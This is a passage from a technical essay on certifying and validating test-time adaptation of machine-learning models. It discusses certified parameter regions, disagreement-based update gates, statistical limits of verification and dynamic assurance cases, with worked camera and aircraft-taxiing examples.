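2. Take labelled examples from the earlier task and pass the whole box through the network with interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest possible value of every intermediate number. This gives limits on each logit that hold for all parameters in the box.
3. Give the correct class its lowest possible logit and every other class its highest. Count the example as right only if the correct class still wins.
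4. Enlarge the box as far as the requirement allows. An optimiser maximises the size of the box plus λ(δ − worst-case failure), adjusting the box and the weight λ in turn. It uses the probability of the correct class at this stage, because accuracy has no useful gradient, and a final check uses accuracy itself.
5. During later updates, move any parameter that leaves the box back to its nearest limit.

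The method is attractive for TTA because its last step takes little compute and preserves the guarantee whatever data or algorithm produced the update.

The labelled sample is finite, so the certificate needs a sampling margin, as the audits described earlier do. The final check should use examples held out when choosing the box, or the margin isn't valid.

### A certificate for the earlier task

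The earlier car–truck classifier has a single parameter b, which is added to the gap between the two logits. Suppose five cars in clear weather have gaps of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and five trucks have gaps of −0.5, −1, −2, −3 and −4. A box from b = −0.9 to b = 0.9 has a certified accuracy of 80%, because the car with a gap of 0.5 is misclassified at b = −0.9 and the truck with a gap of −0.5 is misclassified at b = 0.9. The real accuracy never falls below 90%, since no single value of b misclassifies both. Interval bounds are conservative in this way, and they get looser as a network gets deeper and wider.

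Suppose fog shrinks every gap to a fifth of its size. The frozen model, with b = 0, still gets all ten images right. If adaptation moves b to 0.9, the model labels all five trucks as cars and its accuracy in fog falls to 50%. Yet b is still inside the certified box, and accuracy on the clear images is still 90%.

The certificate therefore limits forgetting, but it doesn't cover correctness on newly shifted data. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues explicitly leave performance on the new data out of their definition of a safe update, because nobody has specified those data in advance. A maker with labelled images of fog, rain and night could compute a region for each condition and keep the parameters where the regions overlap. The certificate would then cover those conditions, but not an unexpected one.

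The experiments are also small. One used a network with two convolutional layers on pairs of MNIST digits. For CIFAR-10, only the final classifier of a ResNet-18 kept learning after the initial task, and the language experiments trained a single linear layer on top of frozen models. Loose bounds allow almost no change to the early layers of a deep network, while Tent adapts normalisation layers throughout the network. The later training used labels, so these experiments don't test TTA itself.

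A certified region can also leave too little room to learn. In one digit experiment, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Using a sample from that task to choose which parameters to free raised accuracy to 73%, but a deployed model won't have a sample of conditions that nobody expected. The best result without such a sample was 39%.

### Validating each update before use

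If every version must pass a test before it goes into service, the maker doesn't need a proof about a whole region. One such test needs no labels. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) builds on the point made earlier about audits, that only the inputs on which two models disagree affect the comparison. Their error rates can therefore differ by no more than the share ρ of such inputs:

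|error of adapted model − error of frozen model| ≤ ρ

If the adapted and unadapted models disagree on 2% of current inputs, adaptation has lowered accuracy across all current inputs by at most two percentage points. This holds even when the correct labels have changed, because the same labels apply to both models.

A system that runs both models can enforce the limit on any stream by letting the adapted model override the frozen one only while the overrides total no more than 2% of the inputs so far. The system's accuracy then stays within two points of the frozen model's, which limits gains as well as losses. The label-free guarantee is therefore tight only where adaptation changes few of the frozen model's answers, and Tent had to change at least 40% of them to gain 40 points on heavy impulse noise.

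Larger changes need labels, and the number of labels grows roughly with (ρ/ε)², where ε is the tolerated loss of accuracy. Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 audits of updates such as retraining and fine-tuning. Of the harmless updates, 56% passed without any labels. Audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when the inputs to label were drawn at random from the whole stream.

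Comparing every version with the same frozen model stops the permitted losses from adding up. If each version is instead compared with its predecessor and may be one point worse, twelve updates can leave the model twelve points worse. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials. It occurred regularly in their simulations of simple approval rules. Rules that controlled errors over the whole sequence reduced it, but they needed labelled monitoring data and assumed a constant patient population.

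Reusing labelled data causes another problem. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) examines a common rule that accepts any update with a better validation score. Across five collections of tasks, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no improvement on new data. Sunaryono's gate reduced this share to at most 1.7% by judging each update on data that wasn't used to choose it and requiring a clear gain. But an operator who only has labels from clear weather can't use the gate to show that an update works in fog.

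*TRACE* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its score separated harmful from harmless updates very well among 20 candidates, without fresh labels, but an update counts as harmful only if error rises on the source data.

A test must also require evidence of safety. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns against releasing a model just because its performance loss isn't statistically significant. With ten labels, hardly any loss would be significant. The paper's procedure keeps the old model unless the evidence rules out an unacceptable loss on every predefined group of inputs.

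A few labels from the current stream can help a great deal. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used them to choose between the frozen model and several adapted predictions for each batch. On images grouped by class, accuracy was 22.6% with one fixed adaptation, 50.9% with the frozen model and 51.3% with their method, so the labels prevented a large loss but brought almost no gain over the frozen model. In another of their tests, three labels per batch turned an average loss of 5.8 points into a gain of 2.3. At the car camera's rate of about 840 batches an hour, three labels per batch would mean about 2,500 labels an hour.

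### Limiting harm whatever the model does

The gates described earlier allow an argument that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. If an independent check blocks every dangerous action, engineers can measure most of what the argument needs, such as the sensor's range, the braking distance and the response time. The position paper *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) suggests that a fixed model inside a Simplex architecture may be preferable where a capable safety controller and a reliable decision module already exist.

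This is the strongest of the three strategies when the danger is a collision, but it doesn't help with a missed tumour. It also leaves half of the main claim unsupported. Kapusta and colleagues require the system to achieve its intended outcomes as well as avoid unacceptable risks, and showing that adaptation is useful still needs labels.

### How far statistical certificates reach

Several papers from 2026 set limits on what repeated testing can establish. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers a gate that accepts or rejects each update on imperfect evidence. Let δ be the chance of accepting a harmful update. If the evidence for good and harmful updates follows two bell curves whose means are Δ standard deviations apart, the best possible gate accepts a good update with probability

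Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the operator tolerates an average of one harmful acceptance in 100,000 updates, so that δ is 0.00001. With Δ = 1, the gate accepts only 55 out of 100,000 good updates. The car camera would produce that many updates in about 120 hours.

This ceiling, which Scrivens calls fundamental, depends on the quality of the evidence. A test on 600 labelled images separates a 20% error rate from a 30% one much better. At the same δ, it would accept about nine in ten of the good updates, but the 100,000 tests would need 60 million labels.

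Scrivens proposes a certified region as a solution. If a model's performance exceeds the required level by a margin m and can't change by more than L per unit of parameter distance, every model within a distance of m/L is acceptable. In a trial on the language model GPT-2, all 50 random changes inside such a region passed. But 92 of 100 changes outside it also passed, and Scrivens estimated L from random directions, whereas gradient updates aren't random. As with the box method, the guarantee covers only the conditions in which someone has established the margin.

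Even a fixed system must pass about three million tests without a failure to support a failure limit of one in a million, by the same arithmetic used earlier for runs without a collapse. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) shows how a proof can reduce that number. If the proof covers 99% of the inputs, 30,000 tests on the remaining 1% are enough. The calculation assumes that the tester knows exactly how often each kind of input occurs in use, and after a distribution shift the tester no longer knows this.

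The certificates in *Available Guardrails* (2026) apply only to the distribution on which the tester issued them. When only the correct outcomes change, reweighting the old data can't help. At 5% severity, fresh labels restored precision to 91%, but the system then gave only about half as many answers, and at 10% severity it gave none.

Adjusting a threshold during use may not help either. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studied a fast model used to choose which possible power-grid failures need a full simulation. On a heavily loaded grid, the model's scores predicted no overload for 97% of a set of dangerous cases. Even with an adaptive threshold, at least about half of the skipped cases were dangerous.

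*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every general self-modifying program, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. This doesn't rule out a certificate for one image classifier with a fixed design and bounded parameters. But part of the argument still applies to such a classifier. A changing system can pass a finite set of tests at every stage and still fail on inputs outside the set. For example, a classifier can pass the same clear-weather test every night and still fail in fog.

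### Keeping the argument up to date

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, point out that online learning can invalidate a safety argument that an assessor has accepted. After an update, the test results in the argument describe an earlier version of the model.

Dynamic assurance cases are meant to keep the safety argument up to date as the system changes. Asaadi and colleagues propose that people revise the written argument between missions, while a program computes a numerical measure of confidence during each mission. Wei and colleagues built a tool that links each claim to the engineering documents and live data behind it and can re-evaluate the claim when either changes. Zheng and colleagues add that an update may need only a local check if it preserves the component's guarantees to the rest of the system, but one that changes what the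 component's outputs mean can invalidate several other claims.

This bookkeeping shows which claims need fresh evidence, but it doesn't produce the evidence. For example, verifying the claim that a camera model detects 95% of pedestrians requires knowing where the pedestrians were.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, automatically raise confidence in a claim while safety indicators show no violations, and cut it quickly when a violation occurs. They tested the method on a construction-cone detector in simulation, where the position of every cone is known. On a real road, a model that confidently misses cones may trigger no violation, and confidence in it would then rise. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) acknowledges a related limit in its own method, whose guarantee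 covers only failures that show up in entropy.

### A wildlife camera

Suppose a camera sorts photographs by species for a biologist, who keeps all the originals. A wrong label wastes a little of the biologist's time. The model adapts only its scales and shifts, returns to its source weights every night, and may override the frozen model on at most 5% of photographs.

The code enforces these limits, and an assessor can check the code. Because overrides are limited, adaptation can add errors on at most 5% of photographs, whatever the weather, so nobody has to show that every model adaptation could produce is good. The fallback is the frozen model, which the biologist was already willing to use. Each month the biologist labels 150 random photographs, which is enough to estimate the total error rate to within ten percentage points.

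The argument rests mainly on an assumption about how people use the counts. If someone starts using them to set hunting quotas, the errors matter much more. A species that appears in 2% of photographs could disappear from the results entirely without breaking the 5% limit.

### An aircraft that taxis by camera

Asaadi and colleagues studied an unmanned aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller uses those estimates to steer. The claim is that the aircraft stays within two metres of the centreline. Their network doesn't learn in operation, but suppose its maker lets it adapt to fog.

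The maker can still limit and log the updates. The argument fails at the claim that every model the updates can reach is acceptable, or that the system catches an unacceptable one in time. A region certified on clear images doesn't cover fog, and there are no labelled images of this particular fog to test an update on.

The computed measure of confidence still leaves the safety argument incomplete. Asaadi and colleagues calculate the probability that the aircraft is within two metres from the network's estimates, the camera image and a detector for unusual images. If the detector flags the fog, confidence drops and the aircraft can stop, which is safe but leaves the adaptation unused. If it doesn't, the calculation uses the relationship between the original network's estimates and true positions in a simulator, and the update has changed that relationship.

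Suppose adaptation fails and the network outputs "on the centreline, pointing straight ahead" for every image, so the controller stops correcting. At 10 m/s, pointing three degrees off the centreline, the aircraft drifts sideways at about half a metre per second. It passes the two-metre limit after four seconds and leaves a 45-metre-wide runway after 43 seconds. At the car camera's frame rate, the label-free alarm described earlier could take 53 seconds to fire, so the aircraft could leave the runway before anything triggers a stop. Stopping is the only adequate fallback, because switching to the frozen network may not help in the fog.

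An independent position sensor that works in fog would repair the safety argument, because the aircraft could stop as soon as the sensor showed it leaving the centreline. But the sensor would also label every camera image with the true offset. The maker could then test each update against those labels, and the adaptation would no longer have to rely on unlabelled images alone.
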